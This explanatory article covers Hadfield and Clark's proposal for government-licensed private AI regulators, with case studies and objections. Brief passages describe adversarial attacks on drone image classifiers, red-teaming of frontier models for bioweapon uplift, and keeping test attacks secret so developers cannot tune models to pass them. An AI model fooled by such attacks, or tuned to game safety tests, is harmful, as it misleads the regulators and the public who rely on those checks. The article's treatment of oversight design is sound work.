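# Regulatory markets: Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for licensed private regulators of AI

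## How regulatory markets would work

In a regulatory market, companies must buy oversight from one of several competing private regulators, which the government licenses and audits. The government sets the results that regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, work out how to achieve those results and charge the firms they oversee. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed using such markets to regulate AI. They offer the scheme as an addition to existing regulation and do not expect it to suit every use of AI.

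### The authors and the versions of the proposal

Hadfield and Clark both have ties to companies that their scheme would regulate. Hadfield holds a chair in AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Her February 2026 CV lists a law degree and an economics doctorate from Stanford, and a post as senior policy advisor to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. She also works part-time as a visiting researcher at Google, according to her website. Clark was a technology journalist and then OpenAI's policy director before co-founding Anthropic, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. In 2026 Anthropic put him in charge of the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of advanced AI on society.

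The idea predates its application to AI. Chapter 10 of Hadfield's book *Rules for a Flat World* (2017) is titled "Markets for Rules", and the later papers build on it. The summary of an EconTalk podcast episode, *Gillian Hadfield on Law and Rules For a Flat World* (2017), describes the book as suggesting that regulation be provided competitively, with government oversight. At a conference that year, Hadfield outlined a model in *Superregulation* (2017) in which private regulators compete for business but need government approval, which makes the government a regulator of regulators.

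*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), a preprint first released in December 2019, applied the idea to AI. Its worked example was commercial drones whose software an attacker can fool. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) rebuilt the argument around two shortcomings of current AI regulation, the technical deficit and the democratic deficit, and added an example of companies that operate in several countries. The law journal *Jurimetrics* had accepted the article by April 2024, according to Hadfield's CV of that month, but did not publish it until its Winter 2026 issue. The published version (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) adds a worked example about testing the most capable AI models and an analysis of regulation in China.

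### The technical deficit and the democratic deficit

Regulators have several established methods, and the proposal borrows from some of them. Under command-and-control regulation, the government writes specific rules for behaviour, technology or processes and punishes firms that break them. Under performance-based regulation, it specifies a result and leaves each firm to decide how to achieve it. Under management-based regulation, it requires each firm to assess the risks of its business and draw up a plan for managing them.

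Hadfield and Clark classify nearly all Western AI regulation as management-based. The European Union's AI Act requires risk management for many systems, while the United States has relied largely on a voluntary framework from its standards agency, NIST. Both call for developers to identify and reduce risks, but neither specifies how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

Hadfield and Clark call the lack of technical detail in law about how an AI system must perform the technical deficit. They contrast it with ordinary product safety rules. Under Canada's toy rules, for example, a doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of contact with a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No comparable test exists for whether an AI system is "fair" or "explainable". In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Gillian Hadfield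 on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, Hadfield said that nobody knows what laws to pass or how to write them, and that any such laws would be out of date immediately.

China is a partial counterexample to the claim that governments cannot write technical rules for AI. Hadfield and Clark report that by 2024 a committee under the country's standards administration had turned new rules on generative AI into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Hadfield and Clark suggest that China can move faster because the Communist Party has direct access to companies, and they note that the tests' effect on the cost and quality of AI systems is unknown. Still, the tests show that a state can specify measurable results for a language model. This also helps the proposal,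 since a regulatory market needs governments that can do so.

Western governments have mostly looked to standards bodies to fill the gap. These are private organizations, usually nonprofits, that publish technical specifications for industry. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Hadfield and Clark think this won't work, partly because the standards also lack the missing detail. ISO's main standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a business to adopt an AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep records, but leaves the business to choose all the technical content.

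Their larger objection concerns who should decide. Rules for AI involve trade-offs between, say, efficiency and equal treatment, and the authors use the term democratic deficit for leaving such choices to private bodies that do not answer to the public. Industry experts write ISO's standards, and most of them work for the companies that will adopt the results. The public cannot even read most of these standards without paying. The authors bought ISO's fourteen AI standards in 2022 for about $2,500, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts. (In 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that standards cited in EU law must be freely available.)

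Hadfield and Clark argue that making committees more open would not solve the problem, because engineers should not be deciding some questions at all. They accept that private experts can set standards where everyone agrees on the goal. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private scientific society, developed safety standards for steamboat boilers, which everyone wanted to stop from exploding. There is no such agreement about discrimination. In 2021 ISO published a technical report on bias in AI systems, which describes sources of bias and sets out statistical measures for detecting it. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialized regulators decide what counts as unlawful discrimination, using legal concepts such as disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a protected group even without intent.

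The ISO example is somewhat weaker than Hadfield and Clark suggest, since a technical report that lists several measures of fairness does not oblige anyone to use a particular one. But a company that needs a single test has to pick from the list, and its choice will favour some people over others because no system can satisfy all the common statistical measures at once. Hadfield and Clark want a government that answers to voters to control that choice.

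### The mechanism

A regulatory market involves governments, private regulators and targets. Targets are the companies and other organizations that the government wants regulated, in this case those that build or use AI.

The government first sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve, either as measurable thresholds or as principles. For self-driving cars, it might set a ceiling on accident rates or require private regulators to maintain public confidence in road safety. For banks, it might set a threshold for consumers' access to credit and a principle that transactions must be traceable.

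In this step, public officials choose the goals, which is Hadfield and Clark's answer to the democratic deficit. How fully it answers the problem depends on how the outcome is worded. A ceiling on accidents leaves little to interpret, but a private regulator enforcing a ban on hiring practices with an unjustifiable disparate impact would have to choose how to measure that impact before any official reviewed its choice.

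Private regulators then apply for licences. An applicant must show that its methods achieve the required outcomes, and the government licenses several applicants in each field so that targets have a choice. The methods can be conventional, such as written rules, inspections and fines, but Hadfield and Clark most want to encourage regulatory technology, meaning tools, often software, that carry out oversight. A private regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to detect behaviour that makes accidents more likely. It could then demand a risk assessment from the manufacturer, or even use technology to modify the vehicles' algorithms.

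The law requires every target to sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay for its services. A target may choose its regulator and switch to another. The regulator's power over the target comes partly from this contract and partly from the government, which authorizes the regulator to impose requirements and collect fines. Regulatory markets differ from ordinary industry standards, which companies can usually ignore, and from performance-based regulation, in which the regulated firm designs its own methods instead of an independent organization designing them.

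Regulated companies are supposed to compare private regulators on cost and efficiency only. The regulators do not compete on quality, meaning how well they achieve public goals, because the licence fixes the quality that all of them must deliver. This differs from the market Hadfield described in a 2019 *Daedalus* essay on legal services, where providers of regulation compete on both cost and quality. People choosing a legal service have reason to want a good one, but an AI company may prefer a lenient regulator, so the AI proposal relies on the licence to prevent regulators from competing on leniency.

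The same feature limits what competition can achieve. Competition rewards a regulator for finding a cheaper way to reach the required outcome, but much less for exceeding that outcome, so safety improvements depend largely on the government's willingness to raise the requirement.

Finally, the government audits the results. It could compare accident rates among the clients of different regulators, for instance, or check random samples of bank transactions for money laundering. If a private regulator falls short, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. This threat is credible only if the government has its own technical experts and the regulator's clients have other regulators to move to. Hadfield and Clark therefore suggest that governments might cap each regulator's market share and make switching easy. They treat the failures of credit rating agencies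 before the 2008 financial crisis, and of American oversight of Boeing, as warnings of what happens when a government neglects this supervision.

### The drone example

Clark and Hadfield first illustrated the scheme with commercial drones and the risk of adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small, deliberate changes to an AI system's input to cause it to make an error. In a well-known demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people still saw a panda, but an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with near certainty. A drone that relies on such software could misidentify what is in front of it.

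In the drone example, a national aviation agency or a city government decides how resistant the drones must be to attack. One criterion might be how often attacks succeed once the drones are in use. Private regulators apply for a licence in each place where they want to work, although one city could accept another's licence. If San Francisco recognized a regulator that Los Angeles had licensed, a delivery company could satisfy both cities with a single contract.

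The regulators would then help drone makers strengthen their software and would test the results. They could keep a collection of test attacks secret so that clients could not prepare their models for those particular tests. Training a model to resist attacks is expensive and can make the drone worse at its ordinary work, so a regulator that reduced either problem would attract clients.

The drone example also includes an exception to the rule against competing on quality. Clark and Hadfield suggest that a government could reward a regulator for raising safety standards with favourable publicity or temporary exclusive access to part of the market. These rewards would give regulators a reason to exceed the minimum, though exclusive access would also restrict competition while it lasted.

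Clark and Hadfield describe two ways to start a regulatory market for drones. A government could pass a law that creates an oversight body, authorizes it to license regulators and requires drone companies to hire one. Alternatively, the drone industry could form a consortium that approves regulators and later hands this role to a public agency. The second path avoids the wait for legislation, but until the handover it is a form of the self-regulation that Clark and Hadfield want to replace.

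### Testing frontier models for bioweapon risk

The main example in the 2026 article concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The government's goal is to reduce the risk that someone uses such a model to help make a biological weapon. The regulatory service is red teaming, testing a model by trying to make it do harmful things.

Hadfield and Clark chose red teaming because a small market for it already exists. AI developers at first used only their own staff, but they have since brought in outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI models. In 2023 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to examine whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons. But developers still decide what counts as an adequate test.

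In a regulatory market, the government would first announce when it expects to license independent testing companies. It would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one of them, whether or not the developer releases its models openly. It would then appoint an expert group as the licensing agency.

At first the group would apply only a general principle. To earn a licence, a testing company would have to show that its work "warrants high confidence" that even the best current efforts to misuse a model would not make terrorists or other non-state actors more able to produce dangerous toxins. The expert group would decide what "high confidence" and the principle's other terms mean. It would give early guidance to likely applicants, rule on the first applications and then review the licence holders often. Over time, the authors expect the group to add more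 specific requirements or numerical measures.

This arrangement lets a government begin before anyone knows how to measure the risk precisely, which is an advantage in a field that changes every few months. But it uses "outcome" in a loose sense. A government can count car accidents and trace them to a particular regulator's clients, but it cannot wait for biological attacks and count those, so the expert group would have to judge the quality of the testing instead. Hadfield and Clark describe the group as focused on outcome measures, yet it would rely heavily on its own opinion of the testers' methods, at least in the early years. Democratic control would also be weaker, because appointed experts would decide how much confidence is enough.

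### Working across borders

AI companies often sell the same product in many countries, each with its own rules. Governments have tried to reduce this burden by agreeing on common rules, but Hadfield and Clark doubt that countries with different values will agree on much beyond general principles. They argue that a company needs only a small number of regulators whose oversight many countries accept, even if those countries' laws differ.

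Their example is a market for checking whether facial recognition systems work equally well for different demographic groups. Seven private regulators offer this service, using three different methods. Each country licenses only the regulators whose methods it trusts. The 2023 version calls the countries A, B and C, while a diagram in the 2026 article uses Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates.

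| Private regulators | Method | Canada | Japan | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Audit the training data to see whether it represents the population | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Run statistical tests on the system's results | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Ask panels of people, similar to juries, to judge test cases | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

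Canada accepts all three methods. Japan does not trust the panels, and the UAE does not trust checks on training data alone. Three companies then choose regulators according to where they want to do business:

- Company X hires regulator 1. It has to meet requirements for its training data only, and it can sell in Canada and Japan.
- Company Y hires regulator 4. It has to pass statistical tests, and it can sell in all three countries.
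- Company Z hires regulator 7. It can sell in Canada and the UAE. If the Japanese market is valuable enough, it can also hire regulator 6 and sell there too.

Each country can set its own demographic targets, and a licensed regulator must apply the targets of the country where it is regulating. Company X might therefore have to give different guarantees about its training data in Canada and Japan, even though it deals with the same regulator in both.

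Governments would also face outside pressure. For example, Company Z might lobby Japan to license regulator 7. Japan could refuse, or it could study regulator 7's results in the other two countries and decide that the panels meet its goals after all. In the 2026 article, Hadfield and Clark apply the same reasoning to the United States and China. The two countries would not need to agree on technical standards, because each could license only the regulators that achieve the outcomes it chooses.

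The example shows how a company could save on compliance without a treaty. But Company Y needs only one regulator because all three countries happen to trust statistical tests. If each country licensed a different set of regulators, companies would need a separate one in every market.

### Why the authors expect a market to help

Clark and Hadfield propose private regulators mainly to attract investment in tools for regulating AI. Companies spend heavily on making AI more capable, and Clark and Hadfield argue that these tools need a comparable source of money. They compare the $16.5 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on research and development in 2017 with the roughly $6 billion spent by the US National Science Foundation. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough because neither figure covers AI alone. The 2026 article also cites an estimate from Georgetown University's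 Emerging Technology Observatory that only 2% of AI research concerns safety.

If the law required AI companies to buy regulatory services, investors could expect a return on better ones. Venture capital firms could back several competing approaches and let most of them fail, which is hard for a government agency to do with public money. More money would therefore flow into regulation, but it would be less certain to produce better tools. That would depend on how demanding the licences were.

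Another reason is that people at the companies that build AI systems have much of the knowledge about how those systems go wrong. Clark and Hadfield hope that some of these experts would leave to found regulatory firms, as engineers often leave large technology companies to found start-ups. Their example was OpenAI's safety and policy team, which could become an independent business that proves its methods to governments and then sells them to AI developers.

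Some people have already moved from AI companies to outside groups without a legal requirement to hire private regulators. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before founding METR. But METR is a nonprofit, and Hadfield and Clark think a licensing scheme would help such groups grow, either through larger donations or by becoming companies that can raise capital. They also expect specialists outside the AI companies to contribute. Staff at medical device companies, for instance, can see early that an approval process designed for fixed products does not suit a device that keeps learning after it goes on sale.

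Clark and Hadfield also argue in the 2020 paper that a private regulator could monitor a company's data more closely than a government agency could, and could perhaps connect its own software directly to the company's systems. They reason that companies hesitate to share sensitive information with governments because they fear officials will misuse it, but already share it with other businesses under contracts and intellectual property rights that limit its use. They offer no evidence that AI developers would be so open with a regulator that can fine them, and the 2026 article does not repeat the argument.

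## Four earlier uses of private regulators

Governments have given regulatory work to private bodies before. In their 2020 paper, Clark and Hadfield examined two cases that went badly, credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX. They also examined two they found more promising, the auditing of medical device makers and the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. None of the four is a full regulatory market, but each has some features of one.

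### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. John Moody introduced the scale, which runs down from AAA, in 1909 for railroad bonds. At first investors paid for the ratings and governments had no part in them. In the 1930s American regulators began to write ratings into their rules, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds that the agencies considered speculative. In 1973, according to Clark and Hadfield, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from a short list of agencies it recognized. Rules for banks, insurers and pension funds later relied on the same list.

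During the 1970s the credit rating agencies stopped charging investors and began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds. An issuer needed a rating before it could sell to banks or pension funds, so the legal scholar Frank Partnoy describes the rating it bought as a "regulatory license". The SEC did not supervise the agencies it had recognized, and it shielded them from lawsuits by investors who relied on their ratings. Courts also accepted the agencies' argument that ratings were opinions protected by the right to free speech.

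Enron still had a high credit rating just before its bankruptcy in 2001. In 2008 the rating agencies suddenly cut whole classes of mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of mortgages, from AAA to junk.

Clark and Hadfield conclude that private regulators without strong oversight might compete only by lowering their standards. They cite a study of S&P, one of the two largest credit rating agencies. In July 2011 S&P found inconsistencies in how it rated one type of bond backed by commercial mortgages. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was about to close, and the deal collapsed. For more than a year afterwards, issuers did not hire S&P to rate that type of bond.

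Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market*, compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same securities. After S&P lost the business, its ratings were on average 0.1 to 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than its rivals'. The gap was wider for large deals and for issuers that sold many such bonds. S&P's ratings of other commercial mortgage bonds showed no such change. The published version, Baghai and Becker (2020), *Reputations and credit ratings*, reports that S&P won back some of the lost business as it eased its standards.

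The change was only a fraction of a notch, and it affected one part of one market. But differences in bond quality cannot explain it, because the agencies were rating the same securities. In its first enforcement action against a major rating agency, the SEC (2015) likewise accused S&P of loosening its criteria to win business and hiding the changes from investors. S&P paid the SEC more than $58 million and agreed not to rate that type of bond for a year.

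More competition among rating agencies can make ratings worse or better. Baghai and Becker cite one earlier study in which corporate bond ratings became inflated as competition increased, and another in which ratings of insurance companies improved after a newcomer challenged a monopoly. They suggest that the difference may be due to the number of existing agencies or to who uses the ratings. Institutional investors are the main users of corporate bond ratings, while insurance ratings are aimed mainly at people buying life insurance.

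Congress has since given the SEC more power over the agencies. A 2006 law created a registration system, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added yearly examinations. But the law still forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them. Its examiners check whether an agency follows its own procedures and manages its conflicts of interest, but not whether its ratings are any good. In its annual staff report, the SEC (2025) warns that registration is not a "seal of approval".

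These examinations do uncover serious problems. In 2023 examiners found that a small agency's assessment system had rewarded analysts for speed without regard to quality. The agency dropped the system, but examiners still saw weaknesses in its controls a year later. The SEC's report does not name the agency, a practice Clark and Hadfield had already criticized.

The market remains concentrated. Ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024, but S&P, Moody's and Fitch had issued 94% of all ratings outstanding a year earlier, compared with 99% in 2007. Government bonds account for most of that total, and without them the three agencies' share was about 79%. In some fields the smaller agencies now lead. DBRS and KBRA each rated more than 40% by value of the American mortgage-backed securities that came to market in the first half of 2024, while S&P and Moody's each rated less than 15%. (A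 security can have several ratings.)

It is unclear whether these newer competitors have made ratings more reliable. The association of American insurance regulators studied confidential ratings of insurers' investments and found that smaller agencies' grades were notably higher on average than the association's own, according to a news report in an annex on the website of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. KBRA called the research "statistically unsound".

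### Boeing and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft safety in the United States, but manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. Before 2004 the FAA appointed engineers inside each company, who were paid by the company but reported directly to the FAA. It then began to recognize units within companies instead. Each unit selects its own staff, the company manages them, and the FAA makes spot checks.

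Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after new flight-control software behaved in ways that Boeing had documented poorly and pilots had not been properly trained to handle. Clark and Hadfield blame the crashes on a failure of regulation. They cite press reports that Boeing managers discouraged employees from reporting problems with the software, and that FAA managers pressed their staff to approve parts of the plane quickly.

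The Transportation Department's inspector general had been warning about this system since 2011. A 2015 report from the office described one FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff doing work on the FAA's behalf. In fiscal year 2014, that inspector reviewed the work of nine of them. Clark and Hadfield do not say which manufacturer employed these people, but they report that the FAA had left its dedicated Boeing office out of the model it used to decide how many inspectors it needed.

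Hadfield and Clark emphasized in 2026 that the FAA's oversight was badly underfunded. Its managers were also part of the problem. In 2012 the inspector general confirmed complaints from FAA staff that their managers were blocking efforts to hold Boeing to account. The managers had overruled a staff recommendation to remove an administrator of Boeing's certification unit. Extra inspectors would not have helped much if their managers ignored what they found.

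The FAA had delegated its work to Boeing, the company it was regulating, which a regulatory market would not allow. Clark and Hadfield imagine that one or more manufacturers had instead spun off a safety company for the FAA to supervise. The FAA could have given that company a goal, such as ensuring that a typical pilot could learn to fly a new plane with a day of study. The company would have had a reason to test both the software and the training, and its staff would not have taken orders from Boeing managers who wanted quick approval.

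This would have removed the most direct conflict of interest. But a private regulator that earned most of its income from Boeing would still have had reason to please it, unless the regulator had other clients and the FAA had other regulators to turn to. That is hard to arrange with so few makers of large passenger jets. Clark and Hadfield warn that two or three regulated companies are too few to sustain a competitive market of regulators.

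### The Medical Device Single Audit Program

Companies that sell medical devices abroad have to satisfy regulators in each country. In 1992 regulators from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union formed a group with industry to work on a single set of rules. They disbanded it in 2011 without achieving uniform regulation. A successor group decided to pursue changes that did not require new legislation, including an arrangement for sharing audits.

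Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a manufacturer hires one private auditor to check it against the standards of every participating country where it sells. When Clark and Hadfield wrote their proposal, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accepted the auditor's report. The program authorizes the auditors, sets the protocols they must follow and observes some of their audits. Manufacturers pay the auditors' fees.

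The program became fully operational in 2017. It grew from 222 manufacturers in January of that year to 2,711 by August 2018, when 14 auditors had full or probationary recognition. The growth suggests that companies prefer one audit to several, but they would do so whether or not the audits were thorough. Clark and Hadfield said it was too early to judge how well the program worked.

The medical device case is the best evidence of the four for the international part of Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Several governments agreed to rely on the same private auditors while keeping their own standards, after nearly two decades of failed attempts to agree on common rules. The case is weaker evidence that a market produces better methods of regulation, because governments set the standards, which can be highly prescriptive, and the auditors follow a common protocol. Auditors can compete to do the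 same audit more cheaply, but they have little freedom to replace it with a better one. The audits also assess how a manufacturer manages quality and do not directly measure how often its devices harm patients.

Clark and Hadfield think a program involving several governments is harder to capture, because an auditor that won over one of them would still have to deal with the others. But sharing the work could also weaken oversight, because governments that can rely on one another's checks may all spend too little on checking, as Clark and Hadfield acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

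### Legal services in England and Wales

Lawyers in England and Wales used to regulate themselves through their professional bodies. In 2001 the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's competition authority, found that several of their rules restricted competition and harmed consumers. The professions did not change the rules, and Parliament passed the Legal Services Act in 2007.

The Act created the Legal Services Board, which regulates the regulators of lawyers. The Board approves these regulators against objectives set out in the Act, supervises them, and can intervene or seek to cancel their authority if they seem likely to fall short of those objectives. Anyone who wants to do certain kinds of legal work, such as representing clients in the higher courts, needs a licence from an approved regulator and pays its fees. Clark and Hadfield counted nine regulators of individual lawyers and say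 the system has all the features of a regulatory market.

In practice the regulators hardly competed. Most had grown out of the old professional bodies, and each regulated a particular profession. The Law Society, for example, had to separate its regulatory work from its advocacy for solicitors, and the new Solicitors Regulation Authority took over the former. A solicitor who preferred the barristers' regulator would have to qualify as a barrister, which takes years of education and training. Few lawyers would do that to escape a costly or outdated rule, so regulators had little fear of losing them. Clark and Hadfield found that the regulators had mostly kept their old methods.

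Law firms and other businesses can change regulators more easily than individuals can. But they could not enter the system until 2012, and several regulators began licensing them only after 2017. Businesses still made up only about a tenth of the market when Clark and Hadfield wrote.

The Act did have benefits. Within three to six years, new kinds of providers and business models had gained about a third of the market. The new providers were more innovative, and their customers were more satisfied. But these benefits seem to have come from competition between providers of legal services. The Act allowed lawyers to work in businesses that the old professional bodies had prohibited, which would have opened the market even with a single regulator.

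Clark and Hadfield believe Parliament could have fixed the switching problem fairly easily if it had set out to create competing regulators. That may be optimistic for a profession in which the regulator's main task is to decide who is qualified. It is more plausible for companies and their products, since a new regulator can test the same product again. To make switching easier, Clark and Hadfield suggest requiring the old regulator to hand over its test results.

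### Lessons for regulatory markets

The four cases met the conditions a regulatory market needs to different degrees. The last three entries describe the situation when Clark and Hadfield were writing.

| Case | Independence from the firms regulated | Competition | Government checks | Threat to withdraw authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies | Separate companies, paid by issuers | Three dominant agencies, with more rivalry in some fields | None at first; now yearly, but not of the ratings' accuracy | Weak for the largest agencies |
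| Boeing's certification unit | None | None | Spot checks by too few inspectors | Weak; FAA managers protected Boeing |
| Medical device auditors | Separate organizations, paid by manufacturers | 14 auditors doing the same audit | Program observes audits | Formal power to withdraw authorization |
| Legal regulators | Formally separate from professional bodies | Nine regulators, but switching is very hard | Supervision by the Legal Services Board | Formal power, but most lawyers could not easily move |

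Clark and Hadfield mainly conclude that private regulation fails without a government agency that has enough money and can resist capture. The failures of the rating agencies and Boeing fit this conclusion, but they also had other causes, since the rating agencies were largely safe from lawsuits and Boeing was checking itself. The cases therefore show that weak oversight is dangerous, but they don't establish that stronger oversight alone would have prevented the failures.

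They also hope that a regulatory market would ease the funding problem, because companies' fees would cover part of the cost of regulation. The rating agencies show the limits of this, since issuers' fees supported large private agencies but did not give the SEC the means or the authority to check the agencies' work. Hadfield and Clark accept in the 2026 article that overseeing private regulators would still need substantial public money.

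The dominance of a few rating agencies is one reason Hadfield and Clark suggest caps on market share. The evidence from credit ratings supports such caps only if the government can detect and punish falling standards. S&P relaxed its standards to win work from rivals, so splitting the market among more agencies could have made the problem worse. Congress has forbidden the SEC to judge the quality of ratings, whereas the government in a regulatory market would have to judge the quality of regulation. The rating agencies' failure therefore shows the risk of competition without such checks, but it does not test the full proposal.

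The rating agencies also show that a threat to withdraw a private regulator's authority can lose its force. Clark and Hadfield note that so many laws and financial contracts depend on the big agencies that removing one would be very disruptive. Narrower penalties have proved more practical. S&P's one-year suspension covered a single type of bond, which other agencies could still rate. The critic Janet Tavakoli nevertheless dismissed the SEC's actions as "cosmetic", according to the Los Angeles Times' *S&P settles charges tied to ratings of mortgage-backed securities* (2015).

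The SEC has also limited an agency's growth by refusing, in August 2026, to register Egan-Jones for two more classes of ratings, asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones is a small agency that issued more than 3,200 ratings of private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts, as Stenlund (2026) reports in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*. Egan-Jones (2026) said that it expected to resolve any concerns and that its three existing registrations were unaffected. Clark and Hadfield suggest separate licences for each field as a starting point for drones, and such licences would let a government penalize a private regulator in the same limited way.

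## Objections to the scheme and the replies

Credit rating agencies came to serve the issuers that paid them, and critics expect private AI regulators to serve the companies they regulate in the same way. Hadfield and Clark accept that this could happen, that some parts of the AI industry may have too few companies to support competing regulators, and that governments may supervise the regulators badly. They believe good design can keep these risks manageable, at least for some uses of AI. This is hardest to show for frontier models, because their worst possible failures are too rare to provide a useful count.

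### Who chooses and pays

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues against developer-paid oversight in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He objects to both Hadfield's regulatory markets and recent bills under which AI developers would hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses or approves to assess the developers.

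Weil argues that a private regulator that depends on a developer for repeat business has reason to be lenient, and that a developer can shop around until it finds one that is. Competition would then reward leniency. Customers would not correct this, because much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on other people. A model that attacked a company's network, for example, might hurt neither its developer nor its user. By contrast, manufacturers pay the certifier Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their products, which works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could injure, so they want the test to be serious.

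Hadfield and Clark concede that private regulators might help their clients cheat on the government's goals. To deter this, they rely mainly on the threat to a regulator's licence. They add that regulators would have reason to expose rivals that cheat to win business, and that a government might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

Weil doubts that the threat of revoking a regulator's licence would work. To judge whether a regulator is too lenient, a government needs a public body that can second-guess technical decisions and withstand pressure from powerful firms. Weil argues that a government with such a body would have much less reason to use private regulators.

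This objection overlooks part of the case for regulatory markets. Hadfield and Clark want private firms mainly to develop new regulatory tools, and a government might be able to judge such tools without being good at inventing them. But this reply works only where judging results is easier than producing them. For example, it is easier to tell whether car accidents have fallen than to work out how to reduce them.

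Independent assessors of AI already depend on the industry to some extent, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess. A government could stop developers from shopping for a lenient regulator by assigning one to each developer and paying it from a levy on the industry. But regulators would then no longer compete for clients, and Hadfield and Clark count on that competition to produce cheaper and better methods.

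Clark has a stake in this question because Anthropic would be among the companies choosing and paying a regulator. Weil does not mention this, and the objection applies regardless of who proposed the scheme.

Supporters of private oversight can also reply that the present situation is worse. A Fortune opinion article supporting IVOs (2026) points out that AI developers now decide for themselves what counts as passing a safety test. Outsiders have no independent way to tell excellent safety practices from mediocre ones.

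### Liability insurance as an alternative

Weil wants the law to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the client if it overestimated it. The insurer would do much of a private regulator's work by assessing the developer, monitoring it while the policy ran and demanding safety improvements as a condition of cover. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, which Weil says would require no expertise in AI.

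Insurers have backed private safety assessment before. UL began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. American car insurers fund an institute that rates the safety of cars. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on a state report, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. A developer has little reason to insure against harm that no court would make it pay for.

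Catastrophes are the main difficulty. An insurer can lose no more than its capital, so it has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times that amount or a thousand times. Weil accepts that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he described some harms as "practically non-compensable". These include human extinction and an accident that killed a million people, because no plausible insurance policy could cover the damages.

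The sums now available to cover AI losses are small. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to the Washington think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Investors could add some money through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but cost investors their capital if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that five large developers could initially support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The bonds would cover about 0.003% of a loss that size.

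Insurers can still price coverage for an event that has never happened. They covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Such estimates could help a regulator, but an insurer has a financial reason to get them right only for losses it would pay.

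Many insurers are currently trying to avoid AI risks. CSIS cites a news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers are wary partly because they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safety controls exist, and partly because many customers rely on the same few models, so a single failure could produce thousands of claims at once. CSIS recommends licensing IVOs to supply the missing information and creating a federal backstop for catastrophic losses. On this view, insurers cannot replace private verifiers because they need the information verifiers would provide.

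Insurers can also compete on leniency. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others in which they underpriced risk to gain market share or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, concludes that a competitive insurance market is the wrong design for frontier AI, and that the law should instead encourage a single specialized insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards and review incidents.

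Developers that shared losses would have good reason to monitor each other. But they would also own the body that oversaw them, and regulatory markets are meant to keep regulators independent of the companies they regulate.

Weil proposes other measures for risks that insurance can't cover. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe, all of them could owe a share of the damages, and courts could award punitive damages after near misses. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Weil would also keep some public oversight of the most extreme risks, so the claim that the government could manage without AI expertise holds only for ordinary harms. Weil replies that many of the same precautions, such as protecting models from theft and monitoring AI agents, reduce both ordinary and extreme risks.

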